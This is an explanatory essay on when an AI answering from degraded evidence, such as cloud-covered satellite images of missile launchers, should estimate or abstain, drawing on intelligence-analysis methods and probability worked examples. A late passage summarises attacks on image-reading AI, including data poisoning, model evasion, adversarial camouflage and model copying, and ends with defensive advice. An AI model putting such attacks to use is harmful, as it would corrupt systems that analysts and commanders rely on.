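# When an AI should estimate and when it should abstain under degraded evidence

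## The choice an AI faces when its evidence is poor

AI systems that answer questions from images, reports or files often work with degraded evidence, which is blurred, partly hidden, incomplete, out of date, possibly deceptive or missing, and so does not support a full answer to the question. The system can estimate and mark its estimate as uncertain, or it can abstain, which means declining to give a judgment because the evidence does not support one. Computer scientists study this choice as selective prediction, and intelligence analysts have long faced it too.

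A satellite image makes a simple case. An AI must say whether a mobile missile launcher is at a certain site. Cloud hides 60% of the ground, and no launcher is visible in the rest. Suppose also that, before the image arrived, past reporting put the chance of a launcher there at one in two. The system could respond in any of these ways:

- a plain answer: "There is no launcher at the site."
- a hedged estimate, which comes with its likelihood, its grounds or both: "The chance that a launcher is at the site is about 38%."
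- a less specific answer, if the back of some vehicle sticks out from under the cloud: "There is a large vehicle at the site."
- a request for better evidence: "Can you supply an image from a clear day?"
- an abstention with reasons: "I can't judge whether a launcher is there, because cloud hides 60% of the ground."
- an abstention without reasons: "I can't answer that."

The 38% comes from counting. Suppose there are 100 sites like this one, 50 of which hold a launcher, and a launcher is equally likely to stand anywhere on the ground. Cloud covers 30 of the 50 launchers and leaves 20 visible. An image with no visible launcher rules out those 20 sites. Of the 80 that remain, 30 hold a launcher, or 37.5%. The image therefore lowers the chance from 50% to about 38%, which is still far from the plain answer's "no". In general, if the chance beforehand was p and cloud hides a share h of the ground,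 the chance afterwards is ph / (ph + 1 − p).

Whether the less specific answer is useful depends on who is asking. Pierson (2026) is a former director for analysis at the National Geospatial-Intelligence Agency, which interprets satellite imagery for the US government. Pierson notes in *Sensing the Threat* that for analysis, it is often enough to know that an object is a tank or a truck. But someone choosing targets may need to tell a T-72 tank from a T-90.

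OpenAI's *Model Spec* (2025), its published rules for how its models should behave, includes a similar choice. A user sends a photo of a blurry pill bottle and asks what the pill is for. OpenAI approves of a reply that admits the label is hard to read and asks for the name of the medicine. It marks two other replies as violations: a bare "I can't answer that" and a statement that the pill looks like ibuprofen. The example comes from the October 2025 version, and OpenAI's *Model Release Notes* (2026) list an August revision with a new section on being clear about capabilities and limits. Asking makes sense for the pill bottle because the user probably has it in hand and a wrong guess could do harm, but at the cloudy site, someone may have to decide before a second image is available.

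### Likelihood, confidence and refusal

Likelihood is the probability that something is true or will happen, such as the 38% chance of a launcher. Analytic confidence is how well founded a judgment is, given its sources, gaps and assumptions. The same likelihood can rest on stronger or weaker evidence. If clear images from 100 days of the past year showed a launcher on 38 of them, an analyst would have good reason to put the chance of one tomorrow at about 38%. An analyst with one cloudy image and an assumption about where launchers park would have much less reason to give the same figure. ODNI's *Analytic Standards* (2015), the rules that the Office of the Director of National Intelligence sets for US intelligence agencies, treat likelihood and confidence separately for this reason.

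AI models add a third quantity, the confidence score, which is a number the model gives, or that software computes from its output, for the chance that its answer is right. The score applies to the answer, not to the presence of a launcher, so a system that answers "no launcher" in the example should score that answer at about 0.62, the chance that none is there. Ortiz (2026), in *Explicit Abstention Knobs for Predictable Reliability in Video Question Answering*, obtained scores from one model both by asking it for a number between 0 and 1 and by computing one from the probabilities it assigned to the answer options. Neither score is analytic confidence, because a score of 0.62 doesn't show whether the answer rests on one image or a hundred.

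Calibration is how closely the probabilities given to statements match how often those statements prove true. If a forecaster says "70% chance of rain" on 100 days and it rains on about 70 of them, the forecaster is well calibrated at that level. Checking calibration takes many cases where the truth was later learned, so one day's weather or one satellite image is not enough.

Abstention differs from policy refusal, which means declining because the request is not allowed, whatever the evidence. Suppose an image clearly shows the launcher, but the person asking is not permitted to receive the locations of weapons. A system that declines here is refusing. If it declines a permitted user because cloud obscures the image, it is abstaining, and a clear image would allow it to answer. *Abstention is not Refusal, But It Affects Safety of Large Language Models* (Lim, Kim and colleagues, 2026) makes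 the same distinction, using "safety refusal" for harmful or disallowed requests, which the model may be able to answer, and "epistemic abstention" for cases where the model lacks a sufficient basis for a reliable answer.

Other researchers define abstention more broadly. *Know Your Limits* (2024), a survey of the field, defines it as refusing to answer a query, and includes refusals over potential harm as well as expressions of uncertainty. It also recognises "partial abstention", such as when a model says it can't answer but suggests what the answer might be. *AbstentionBench* (2025) tests whether models decline questions they should not answer directly, and its grading instructions count "I am not sure" as an abstention. Under definitions this broad, a heavily hedged estimate could also count as an abstention, so abstention rates from two studies may not measure the same behaviour.

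An abstention without reasons is hard to interpret. An AI might say "I can't answer that" because an image is cloudy, because the request is forbidden, or because of how the question is worded. *LLM Abstention Can Be a Prompt Artifact, in Addition to Genuine Uncertainty* (2025) describes models that decline problems they can solve, sometimes merely because the prompt includes an extra answer option. Someone who sees only that reply can't tell whether to find a better image, change a permission or rephrase the question.

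### Five kinds of degraded evidence

ODNI asks analysts to describe what affects the quality of their sources, including accuracy, completeness, age and possible deception, and to note gaps in what they know. Degraded evidence falls into five kinds that largely match these concerns: poor quality, partial view, age, possible deception and complete absence. Each misleads differently, and a single image can have several of these problems at once.

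Poor quality means blur, glare, noise or low resolution, which remove detail and leave the outline. In a coarse image, a launcher and a fuel tanker may both look like a long pale shape, and the viewer may be tempted to choose whichever one they expected. The ibuprofen guess is the same mistake, because it substitutes a common medicine for a label that can't be read. Blur is at least visible, so a person or a system has a chance of noticing it.

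A partial view often gives no sign that anything is missing. The visible ground can be sharp, and the mistake is to treat it as the whole area and conclude from "no launcher in view" that there is no launcher. The National Academies' *Intelligence Analysis* (2011) reviews research going back to the 1970s, which found that people fail to recognise missing information and are overconfident in their judgments. AI models can make the same mistake. Ortiz gave a model frames from a video of two dogs and asked how one kept the other down. The model chose the right answer when given 18 frames, but with 6 it chose a wrong one, still with a confidence score of 0.70. The six frames themselves were fine, but the moments that mattered fell between them.

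Age is a different problem, because a report that was right when it was written may no longer be. During the 2026 war with Iran, *US intelligence assesses Iran maintains significant missile launching capability, sources say*, by Britzky, Bertrand and colleagues at CNN, reported that Iran was having success in firing from mobile launchers and then moving them, which made them difficult to track. Recent images were also harder to get for a time because of a hold on commercial satellite imagery of the Middle East. Anyone who relied on that imagery had older pictures or none during the hold. The Foreign Policy Research Institute's *Iranian Missile Production Infrastructure after Epic Fury*, published in October 2026, offers an update on missile production sites after the hold ended. An image from three months ago looks as sharp as one from this morning, so a reader can tell its age only from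 its date.

Sharp images can make deception more effective, because a sharp picture of a decoy is more convincing than a blurred picture of a real launcher. וולמן (2026), in *לא רק טילים ומטוסים* ("Not Only Missiles and Planes"), an article on the Israeli news site ynet, describes satellite images altered with AI and decoy targets in the same war. A crew can also use cloud to deceive. The 38% estimate assumed that a launcher could be anywhere on the site. If its crew always parks under cloud when there is any, seeing no launcher on the clear ground is not evidence that there is no launcher on the site, and the chance stays at 50%. The same image therefore gives estimates 12 percentage points apart, depending on the assumption about the crew's habits.

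Sometimes the evidence is missing entirely, as when a satellite pass is missed or nobody attaches the file. Analysts call this a collection gap, meaning something relevant that nobody observed or obtained. Ground hidden by cloud is also a collection gap. People can easily misread an empty record as a negative finding. "No launcher reported" could mean that someone searched the site and found nothing, or that nobody searched. An AI model may also fill the gap with whatever is typical of such sites. It could defensibly reply "about 50%, from past reporting alone", but it would be inventing any description of what the missing image shows.

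### What analysts can and cannot teach

Imagery and intelligence analysts are a useful model for AI systems because they must report on the evidence they have, even when it is poor, to people who will act on it. In October 1962, as Pierson recalls, photo interpreters spotted Soviet missiles in Cuba, and their finding left the US president thirteen days to respond. The profession has also drawn lessons from failures such as the US intelligence estimate of October 2002 on Iraq's weapons of mass destruction. That flawed analysis preceded the 2003 war and, according to the National Intelligence University, contained unexplained language about confidence. In 2004 Congress required reviewers to check whether intelligence reports properly express their uncertainties. Under ODNI's standards, analysts also "should not avoid difficult judgments" to reduce the risk of being wrong.

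Analysts have faced the launcher problem across an entire country. In April 2026, Britzky and colleagues reported US assessments that roughly half of Iran's launchers were still intact. The Pentagon's spokesman called the report "completely wrong". Israeli officials put the number of operational launchers at 20–25%. Part of the difference lay in how each side counted launchers it could not see or reach. Israel left out those that strikes had buried or shut inside tunnels, and the US total may have included them. In May, The Irish Times' *US intelligence shows Iran retains substantial missile capabilities* (2026) gave a US figure of about 70% for mobile launchers still in the field. Such a percentage means little without an explanation of how it treats hidden launchers, and an AI's answer about the cloudy site needs the same kind of explanation.

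The comparison between analyst and AI has limits. The overseer is the person or body that relies on a system's output, checks it and answers for its use. An overseer can question an analyst about a judgment and review others from earlier in the analyst's career. Pierson points out that analysts are also personally responsible for judgments that may influence military action. A model that marks vehicles in images may return just a label and a score, and Pierson finds limited doctrine for handling such scores. Pierson also reports that sensors now generate more imagery in a day than the whole Cold War enterprise processed in a year, and no workforce can keep up with it unaided. An analyst who habitually overlooks cloud affects only their own reports, while the same fault in a widely used model affects every site the model covers. Developers can retrain the model and remove the fault everywhere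 at once, but the new version's reliability then needs to be checked again.

Anyone who builds or oversees such a system has to ask how it should choose among the possible responses and what its overseers lose with each choice. OpenAI ranks the outcomes, from best to worst, as a confident right answer, a hedged right answer, no answer, a hedged wrong answer and a confident wrong answer. The ranking is reasonable, but a system looking at a cloudy site doesn't know whether its answer would be right when it has to respond. It has a likelihood of 38%, an assumption about where launchers park, and perhaps some idea of how serious a mistake would be. If it reports the 38%, its overseers may act on a number supported by very little evidence, but if it abstains, they may have to act without the estimate.

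## Grading the evidence and recording what is missing

A system needs to establish how much its evidence could show before it reports a likelihood or abstains. Imagery analysts try to judge how much an image could show before they interpret it, because someone who expects to see a launcher may decide that the image is clear enough to prove one is there.

In the 1960s, US Army researchers turned this into a procedure. Jeffrey (1973), in *Effect of Photo Degradation on Interpreter Performance*, describes their catalogue of 231 photographs, which varied in scale, sharpness and scene clutter. An interpreter matched a new photograph to the most similar one in the catalogue, then used a table to look up the expected accuracy in detecting and identifying targets. The developers of an AI system can build a similar table by testing the system on images of known quality, so that they know how often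 it is right about hazy images before anyone relies on it to interpret one.

### What an image can support

Until 1972, according to the trade publication SpaceNews, photo interpreters subjectively rated the usefulness of an image as poor, fair, good or very good. The National Imagery Interpretability Rating Scale (NIIRS) replaced these words with levels from 0 to 9. Each level lists sample tasks, and an analyst rates an image by the hardest tasks it would allow. Each level above 0 corresponds to a range of ground resolved distance, which is roughly the size of the smallest detail an analyst can make out on the ground. The distances below come from IEEE's *National Image Interpretability Rating Scales* (2022). The tasks are for ordinary visible-light images and come from the Federation of American Scientists' *Civil NIIRS Reference Guide*.

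| Level | Ground resolved distance | What an analyst can make out |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | none | Nothing, because of obscuration, degradation or very poor resolution |
| 1 | over 9 m | A medium-sized port |
| 2 | 4.5–9 m | Large hangars at an airfield |
| 3 | 2.5–4.5 m | Whether there are support vehicles at a mobile missile base |
| 4 | 1.2–2.5 m | The general type of wheeled vehicles standing in groups |
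| 5 | 0.75–1.2 m | Which vehicles at a known missile base are launchers and which are support vans, if no camouflage covers them |
| 6 | 0.40–0.75 m | The spare tyre on a medium-sized truck |
| 7 | 0.20–0.40 m | Ladders and vents on an electronics van |
| 8 | 0.10–0.20 m | Joints and welds on a missile launcher |
| 9 | under 0.10 m | The registration number of a truck |

An analyst looking for the launcher needs at least level 5. A level 3 image would show whether support vehicles were at the base, but not which vehicle was the launcher. Level 5 is enough only if the analyst knows the place is a missile base. Away from a known missile site, identifying a vehicle that carries and raises missiles takes level 7 in SpaceNews's examples. A system that is told what the site is can therefore get more out of the same image, but if the description is wrong, its answer may be wrong too.

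A grade also has to apply to a stated area. SpaceNews points out that a high-quality image can have no interpretability, as with hundreds of thousands of pictures of cloud. The launcher image shows 40% of the site sharply, and cloud hides the other 60%. Recording level 5 for the visible part and level 0 for the rest is more accurate than giving the whole site a single grade, which would either conceal the cloud or discard the visible ground.

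Radar, infrared and multispectral images (which record several bands of light, some of them invisible) each have their own scale, and the same level corresponds to different tasks on different scales. At level 5, an analyst can tell a launcher from a support van in a visible-light image, whereas the matching radar task is only to detect such equipment. Irvine (1997), in *National imagery interpretability rating scales (NIIRS)*, explains that the developers of these scales had to devise suitable tasks, relate them to levels of image quality and check that the scales worked in practice. The scales describe what human analysts can do. A model may miss an object at a level where people still find it, or find one that people miss, so its developers need to measure its accuracy at each level.

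### From detecting an object to identifying it

An image may be good enough to show that something is there but not what it is. John Johnson, who worked on night vision equipment for the US Army, put numbers on this in 1958. Johnson measured detail in cycles, where one cycle is a pair of light and dark bars and takes up at least two pixels. Sjaardema, Smith and Birch (2015), in *History and Evolution of the Johnson Criteria*, list how many cycles have to fit across an object for observers to succeed half the time:

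- detection (something of military interest is there): about 1 cycle
- orientation (which way it points): about 1.4
- recognition (its class, such as a tank or a jeep): about 4
- identification (which member of the class it is): about 6.4

A later equation extends this to other chances of success. If an object spans N cycles and a task needs N50 cycles for a 50% chance of success, let r = N / N50. An observer with unlimited time then succeeds with probability r^E / (1 + r^E), where E = 2.7 + 0.7r. If the launcher spans 4 cycles, the observer is almost certain to detect it, but has a 50% chance of recognising it as a launcher and about a 19% chance of identifying the model. The observer can therefore be justified in firmly reporting an object while abstaining on which model it is. At 6.4 cycles, the chance of recognising it as a launcher rises to about 86% and the chance of identifying the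 model to 50%.

Johnson intended these figures as a rough guide for one Army laboratory. Sjaardema and colleagues at Sandia National Laboratories conclude that the original criteria no longer reflect current research. They found no later model that predicts detection in all kinds of bad weather, and few that allow for differences between observers. In a 1969 study they review, individual observers' scores for recognising letters and other symbols ranged from 50% to 97%. Simple rules of thumb for satellite images do show the same trend as Johnson's figures, though. Pike's *Resolution Comparison* (1997) puts recognition of vehicles at a resolution of 1 metre and identification at 25 centimetres, with 50 centimetres marginal.

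Jeffrey's experiment shows what happens when interpreters go beyond what an image supports. The data came from 26 Army image interpreters, most of them recently trained. Each examined 13 aerial scenes, which the researchers had reproduced at smaller scales, with added haze or blur, or with some combination of these. Each scene had about 15 circled areas, roughly eight of which held a military target. The interpreters had to say whether each area held a target and, if so, name it.

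On the best photographs, the interpreters classified 80% of the areas correctly, and 56% of the identifications they offered were right. On small photographs with heavy haze, those figures fell to 62% and 19%. The 62% was only slightly better than the score of just over 50% they would have got by calling every area a target. A single flaw, such as haze, barely affected detection but significantly reduced the accuracy of identification. Combined flaws usually hurt both, although interpreters coped fairly well with haze and blur together when the photograph was at the largest scale.

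As the photographs got worse, the interpreters made more detection errors, most of them false alarms in which they reported targets that were not there. The rules of the experiment probably contributed, because interpreters had to give a verdict on every area and could not answer "can't tell". An AI system that must always choose a label has the same constraint.

*Explaining raw data complexity to improve satellite onboard processing* (2025) describes a related test of neural networks trained to find ships in simulated raw satellite images, which lack the usual corrections. The models still detected most of what they had detected in processed images, but the degradation significantly affected the precision and confidence of their predictions. Precision normally means the share of reported objects that are real, so the problem was again false alarms more than missed objects, which an overseer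 would not learn from a report that the model "still detects ships" in poor images.

### Grading reports and their sources

Imagery is only part of the evidence in the launcher example. The chance of a launcher before the image arrived came from past reporting, and that needs grading as well. Many intelligence and military organisations use the Admiralty code, which British naval intelligence developed during the Second World War and NATO later adopted. It gives a report a letter for the reliability of its source and a number for the credibility of its content. Samet (1975), in *Subjective Interpretation of Reliability and Accuracy Scales for Evaluating Military Intelligence*, sets out the labels:

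| Reliability of the source | Credibility of the information |
|---|---|
| A: completely reliable | 1: confirmed by other sources |
| B: usually reliable | 2: probably true |
| C: fairly reliable | 3: possibly true |
| D: not usually reliable | 4: doubtfully true |
| E: unreliable | 5: improbable |
| F: reliability cannot be judged | 6: truth cannot be judged |

Suppose a driver whose earlier reports have usually been right says a launcher arrived at the site last night. If nothing else supports or contradicts the report, an analyst might grade it B3. The letter depends on the driver's record, and the number depends on how well the claim fits other information. Analysts are supposed to judge the two separately, because a source's record doesn't determine whether a particular report is true.

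F and 6 are easy to misuse in software because they come last in the table but don't mean "worst". A new source gets an F because nobody has a record to judge it by, which makes F a form of abstention. A program that turned the letters into scores from 6 down to 1 would treat an unknown source as less trustworthy than a source known to lie.

People do not apply the code very consistently. In a 1960s Army exercise that Samet reviews, 87% of the ratings paired matching positions on the two scales, such as A1 or C3, and B2 alone made up 74%. This suggests that raters were not judging source and content separately. Irwin and Mandel, who study intelligence methods, suggest that B2 is a safe choice because it marks a report as useful without sounding overconfident. In a follow-up study, officers on an intelligence course disagreed with the instructors' answer about 15% of the time on reliability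 and 49% on credibility. A flow diagram that led them through the decision did not help.

Readers also interpret the ratings differently. Samet asked 37 Army captains who had nearly finished their intelligence training to turn the ratings into probabilities that a report was true. Each officer gave fairly similar probabilities when retested two weeks later, but the probabilities differed widely between officers. About three quarters of the officers treated the two scales as closely linked, and the number affected their estimates much more than the letter. So two officers can't be sure that they mean the same thing by B2.

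Mismatched ratings such as A5, an improbable report from an excellent source, seem especially hard to use. Mandel, Irwin and colleagues (2023) found that analysts who rated the same reports twice were less consistent when the letter and number disagreed. Some of that difference may have come from how they measured consistency. Kelly, Budescu and colleagues (2025) studied the question with 74 analysts and 175 other people. They note that the earlier measure tends to give smaller values when ratings are near the ends of the scale, where matched codes usually put them.

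Samet proposed replacing the code with a single probability that the report is true, based on everything known, including how often the source had been right. Such a number would be easier for software to use and for overseers to check. But it would not show whether the doubt was about the source or the story, and an analyst may need to investigate a doubtful source but look for independent confirmation of a doubtful story. An AI system would do better to store the code with the facts behind it, such as "right in 14 of 20 reports checked".

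Samet asks how much a confirmation rating of 1 is worth when a few sources confirm each other by repeating the same very improbable item. If five files in an archive all repeat one original report, a system that counts files will count one piece of evidence five times.

### What "nothing seen" is worth

The last section assumed a 50% prior chance that a launcher was present and an observer who would never miss one in plain view. Now suppose that the prior chance, based on past reporting, is 30%. Cloud still hides 60% of the ground, and the system spots a launcher in view 90% of the time. It reports that it has seen none.

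Imagine 1,000 sites like this one, with launchers at 300 of them. If the launchers are spread evenly over the ground, 120 are in view and 180 are under cloud. The system spots 108 of the 120 in view and misses 12, so 192 sites have a launcher it has not seen. It has also seen nothing at the 700 empty sites. The chance that a site with no sighting holds a launcher is therefore 192 / 892, or about 0.22.

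Under a clear sky, all 300 launchers would be in view. The system would spot 270 and miss 30, so the chance that a launcher is present when the system spots none would fall to 30 / 730, or about 0.04. In general, if p is the chance beforehand that a launcher is present, v the share of ground viewed and d the chance of spotting a launcher in view, the chance after the system spots none is p(1 − vd) / (1 − pvd).

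The system reports "no launcher detected" for both sites, yet one is about five times as likely as the other to hold a launcher. That output means little unless the reader also knows how much of the ground the system viewed. The next table shows how the estimate changes with the share of ground viewed, for systems that spot 90% and 60% of the launchers in view.

| Share of ground viewed | Chance of a launcher if the system spots 90% | Chance of a launcher if the system spots 60% |
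|---|---|---|
| 0% | 0.30 | 0.30 |
| 40% | 0.22 | 0.25 |
| 80% | 0.11 | 0.18 |
| 100% | 0.04 | 0.15 |

The better system makes a large difference under a clear sky but very little when clouds hide 60% of the ground. Even a perfect system would then lower the chance only to 0.20. The main problem in the cloudy case is the hidden ground, so developers would gain little there by improving the model.

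The share of ground is a stand-in for the share of places where a launcher might be. If 90% of the likely parking places are under the cloud, the system has in effect viewed 10% of the site, and the chance falls only from 0.30 to 0.28.

The calculation also assumes that the system never reports a launcher at an empty site. False alarms matter more when the system does report a launcher. Across the same 1,000 cloudy sites, it makes 108 correct sightings. If it also raises a false alarm at 5% of the 700 empty sites, it adds 35 false sightings, and about three in four of its reports are correct. If haze raises the false alarm rate to 20%, it adds 140 false sightings, and fewer than half of its reports are correct. Jeffrey's interpreters also raised more false alarms as their photographs got worse.

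### Cuba in 1962 and Iraq before 2003

No U-2 spy plane photographed the interior of western Cuba between 5 September and 14 October 1962, in the weeks before US photo interpreters found Soviet ballistic missiles on the island. On 29 August, a U-2 had photographed new Soviet air defence missiles in Cuba, of a type that could shoot down a U-2. On 9 September, China brought down a U-2 flown by a Taiwanese pilot. Officials in Washington worried about losing a plane over Cuba, so they limited flights there to the edges of the island and short crossings. Bad weather delayed some of these flights.

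US intelligence agencies issued a special estimate, *The Military Buildup in Cuba*, on 19 September, in the middle of this gap. They acknowledged that the Soviet Union would gain a considerable military advantage from putting medium-range missiles in Cuba, but judged that doing so would not fit Soviet practice or policy as they understood them. John McCone, the director of central intelligence, suspected otherwise because he thought the air defences were probably there to protect something important. By 19 September, the first missiles had already reached the island. A U-2 photographed them on 14 October, on the first flight over the area since the gap began.

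In the launcher formula, the share of that ground viewed during the gap was zero, so the lack of missile photographs was no reason to lower the estimate. The August pictures could not help either, because they were taken before the missiles arrived. The estimate was based mainly on an argument about Soviet behaviour and only partly on the photographs. Still, an assumption about what an opponent usually does is hardest to correct when nobody is collecting evidence that could contradict it.

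Before the Iraq war, analysts saw what looked like growing activity at sites they suspected of handling chemical weapons, and took it as a sign that Iraq was producing such weapons again. A US commission led by Laurence Silberman and Charles Robb, which reported in 2005 on what intelligence agencies had got wrong about Iraq's weapons, found that satellites had also begun to photograph those sites more often. The apparent growth may have come, at least in part, from the extra images.

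Suppose trucks are present at a depot on 30% of days. Ten images in a year would show trucks about 3 times, and 40 images the next year would show them about 12 times, although nothing at the depot has changed. Dividing sightings by images gives about 30% in both years, so the additional images are not mistaken for additional activity. The rate can still mislead if collectors take the extra images on days when they expect activity.

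The same mistake is easy to build into an AI system. Pierson describes change detection, in which software looks for departures from a known baseline, as one of the main uses of computer vision. If the software counts detections per month, it will report a surge whenever a satellite company adds more passes over the site. An analyst may notice that there are more photographs, but a commander who sees only a rising line on a chart can't tell that the extra photographs caused it.

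### Old evidence and deception

On 7 May 1999, during NATO's air campaign against Yugoslavia, a US bomber struck the Chinese embassy in Belgrade and killed three people. The CIA had nominated the target believing it was the headquarters of a Yugoslav arms agency. George Tenet, then the CIA's director, told Congress that July that officers had used a flawed method to locate the agency from its street address. The military and intelligence databases that should have exposed the mistake did not have the embassy's correct location, although the embassy had moved in 1996. Satellite images showed no flag or other sign that the building was an embassy. China rejected the explanation that the attack was an accident.

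A sharper image would not have helped, because a building's use often can't be seen from above. The databases might have caught the error, but they were out of date in the same way, so checking several of them was little better than checking one. Their agreement looked like confirmation, which is the problem Samet raised about sources that repeat each other.

Every piece of evidence therefore needs the date on which someone observed the fact, which may be years earlier than the date of the file that contains it. The reader also needs to know roughly how fast the subject changes. An embassy may stay at one address for decades, while a launcher can leave within the hour. Suppose a clear image shows a launcher that has a one in five chance of leaving on any given day. The chance that it has stayed is about 51% after three days and 21% after a week. An image of an empty site also becomes less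 informative with age. Under the clear sky, seeing nothing lowered the chance of a launcher from 0.30 to 0.04, but that chance rises back towards 0.30 as launchers move around.

An AI model can itself be out of date. Pierson warns that models trained on a fixed set of images can quickly become obsolete as adversaries modify their equipment and use deception. Approval procedures for military software can also prevent a model from being updated as conditions change. A model trained on pictures of last year's launchers may miss a new version in an image taken this morning. The record should therefore include the date of the model's training data as well as the date of the image.

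Deception aimed at AI is a further problem because it may not fool a person at all. Jingjie He's *The emerging AI battlespace* (2026) describes several ways to attack AI that reads satellite images. In data poisoning, the attacker tampers with the images used to train a model so that it learns to misclassify certain objects. In model evasion, the attacker alters the images the trained model will later see, in small ways that a human viewer may not notice. An attacker may also try to steal the training data, or query a model repeatedly to build a copy of it.

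Camouflage patterns designed to confuse a model could hide a launcher. In theory, according to He, they could also create decoys and flood a system with false alarms, particularly when it is tracking moving objects. The implications for satellite imagery still need thorough study, He adds, so this is more a warning about what is possible than a record of successful attacks. If a pattern cut the chance of spotting a launcher in view from 90% to 45%, seeing nothing under a clear sky would leave a 0.19 chance of a launcher instead of 0.04. A system that didn't account for the pattern would still report 0.04.

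A high image rating doesn't show that an object is genuine, because the rating describes only how much detail is visible. Comparing different types of image can help. The IEEE summary lists telling tanks from three-dimensional decoys as a level 7 task for multispectral images, and detecting camouflage netting large enough to cover a tank as a level 6 task. He also recommends strict quality control for data and models, and better monitoring of systems in use.

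### The gap record

When evidence is missing, the system or analyst should leave a record of what is missing. ODNI's standards say that analysts should "identify and address critical information gaps" and work with collectors, the people who run satellites and other sources, on ways to obtain the information. A collector can't do much with "imagery was inconclusive". A useful record of a gap has four fields, which for the launcher might read:

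| Field | Entry |
|---|---|
| What was sought | A mobile missile launcher anywhere on the site, in enough detail to tell it from a support van (level 5) |
| What was not seen | No launcher on the 40% of the ground in view; the other 60% was not viewed |
| Why | Cloud, in the only image taken that day |
| What would fill the gap | A level 5 visible-light image under a clear sky, or a radar image, which cloud does not block |

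The first field records whether anyone looked for a launcher, since an analyst may have used the image only to count buildings. The second field records which ground was searched and which was not, and the 0.22 and the 0.04 both depend on that distinction.

The remedy for a gap depends on its cause. Collectors can wait for cloud to clear, but if the satellite never passed over the site, someone has to schedule a pass. If officials have restricted flights, as they did over Cuba, only a change of policy will help. If the launcher is hidden under a roof, another picture from above may show no more than the first.

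The last field should record what the new evidence could and could not settle. At level 5, a radar image might show missile equipment under the cloud without showing whether it is a launcher or a van. Deciding whether a second image is worth waiting for is a separate step, but it requires this information.

Software can fill in much of the record without relying on the AI model's account of what it saw. It can calculate the share of the site under cloud and copy the date and coverage from the image file. For repeated observations, it can log the number of images taken, so that nobody mistakes more images for more activity. A person still has to check what these entries leave out, such as whether the visible part of the site includes the places where a launcher would normally park.

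Assumptions often fill gaps in the evidence. Under ODNI's standards, analysts should state the assumptions that bridge important gaps and explain what follows if they are wrong. In the launcher example, the record should show that the 0.22 figure is based on the assumption that a launcher is equally likely to stand anywhere on the site, and that the figure would be 0.30 if the crew always parked under cloud.

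Analysts may be reluctant to write all this down. Wolfberg (2023), in *In the Face of Ambiguity*, interviewed 26 intelligence analysts and found that those who work with imagery face ambiguity constantly, while military commanders and policymakers expect the analysts' products to be precise and accurate. That pressure makes it tempting to leave a gap out of the finished report, but less so if every report has to include the record, even when the entry is only "none known". Keeping the record doesn't have to delay the judgment. ODNI also requires analysis to arrive in time to be acted on, so an analyst can send the estimate and the list of gaps together while collectors look for the missing evidence.

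## Keeping likelihood, confidence and evidence apart in the report

An analyst who has graded the evidence and recorded its gaps still has to write a judgment that readers will understand as intended. Sherman Kent's *Words of Estimative Probability* (1964) describes how easily this goes wrong. Kent sat on the Board of National Estimates, which oversaw the US government's most authoritative intelligence judgments. In March 1951, the board produced an estimate that called a Soviet-bloc attack on Yugoslavia that year a "serious possibility".

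A few days later, the head of the State Department's policy planning staff asked Kent what odds the phrase stood for. Kent said about 65 to 35 in favour of an attack. This jolted the official, whose staff had taken the phrase to mean much lower odds. Kent then asked the other board members, who had agreed to the wording, what odds they had meant. The lowest answer was 20 to 80 and the highest was 80 to 20.

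Kent and a colleague, Max Foster, tried to assign fixed meanings to such words. Their first chart started with 11 phrases and gave odds for each, but the distinctions were finer than the evidence could justify. They then started with the numbers instead and ended up with five levels: "almost certain" (about 93%), "probable" (75%), "chances about even" (50%), "probably not" (30%) and "almost certainly not" (7%). The margins ranged from 5 to 12 percentage points.

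They kept "possible" for things that were neither certain nor impossible, but for which the evidence gave no basis for estimating odds. Writers were not to strengthen or weaken it with words like "serious" or "distinct". An analyst who writes "it is possible that a launcher is under the cloud" in this sense abstains on the likelihood but still alerts the reader to something worth planning for.

Photo interpreters used the same words differently. They wrote "possible" when one explanation of a site was reasonable and more likely than the others they had considered, and Kent thought this matched "probable" on the chart. Their "probable" matched "almost certain". An AI system that summarises imagery reports and national estimates together could therefore copy "possible" from one to the other and change its meaning.

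Kent also noticed that stacking hedges should lower the odds, although writers almost never intend it to. If "we believe" and "likely" each stand for 75%, then "we believe it likely" should mean about 56%. An AI's "it appears that there may possibly be a launcher" has the same fault, because the reader can't tell how many of the hedges are meant to lower the odds.

Some of Kent's colleagues, whom he called the "poets", argued that artificial definitions gave language a bogus precision and that many readers would miss the precise meaning anyway. A survey by Wark gave some support to the second objection. *The Definition of Some Estimative Expressions*, a companion to Kent's essay, reports that people generally agreed on the meaning of "probable" and some equivalents, but disagreed much more on other terms. The CIA later conceded, in its introduction to Kent's essay, that the efforts to quantify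 judgments "did not prevail".

### Seven bands of likelihood

US agencies eventually adopted a chart in Intelligence Community Directive 203, which sets out ODNI's analytic standards. The directive grew out of a 2004 law that required ODNI to make someone responsible for the quality of finished intelligence, according to the Belfer Center (2024), a research centre at Harvard University. ODNI issued the directive in 2007 and revised it in 2015. The chart divides likelihood into seven bands and offers two sets of terms for them. The UK has its own seven-band scale, the Probability Yardstick.

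| US terms | US range | UK term | UK range |
|---|---|---|---|
| almost no chance, or remote | 1–5% | remote chance | 0–5% |
| very unlikely, or highly improbable | 5–20% | highly unlikely | 10–20% |
| unlikely, or improbable | 20–45% | unlikely | 25–35% |
| roughly even chance, or roughly even odds | 45–55% | realistic possibility | 40–50% |
| likely, or probable | 55–80% | likely, or probable | 55–75% |
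| very likely, or highly probable | 80–95% | highly likely | 80–90% |
| almost certain, or nearly certain | 95–99% | almost certain | 95–100% |

The last section put the chance of a launcher at the cloudy site at about 22%. On the US scale, that is "unlikely". On the UK scale, it falls between "highly unlikely", which stops at 20%, and "unlikely", which starts at 25%, so an analyst would have to round it up or down. The US bands leave no gaps, but some are wide. "Unlikely" covers both the 22% and the 30% that would apply if the crew always parked under cloud, so a reader who sees only the word won't learn that the assumption about parking affects the estimate.

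The wording can also make a danger sound smaller than it is. Kent worried that if an analyst called a 30% chance of something important "improbable", readers would probably take the word as much more negative than the analyst intended. Similarly, "there is about a one in five chance that a launcher is at the site" gives a commander more reason to prepare for one than "a launcher is unlikely".

The UK government's *Explaining Uncertainty in UK Intelligence Assessment* (2025) defends stating likelihood in words. Most intelligence judgments do not come from quantitative data, so a figure such as 55% could make them look more precise than they are. This concern partly applies to the launcher estimate, because the formula that produced the 22% uses a 30% prior that someone drew from past reporting. An AI system can reasonably give both forms, as in "unlikely (about 22%)". The number shows where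 the estimate lies in the wide band that "unlikely" covers, and "about" indicates that the last digit is not reliable.

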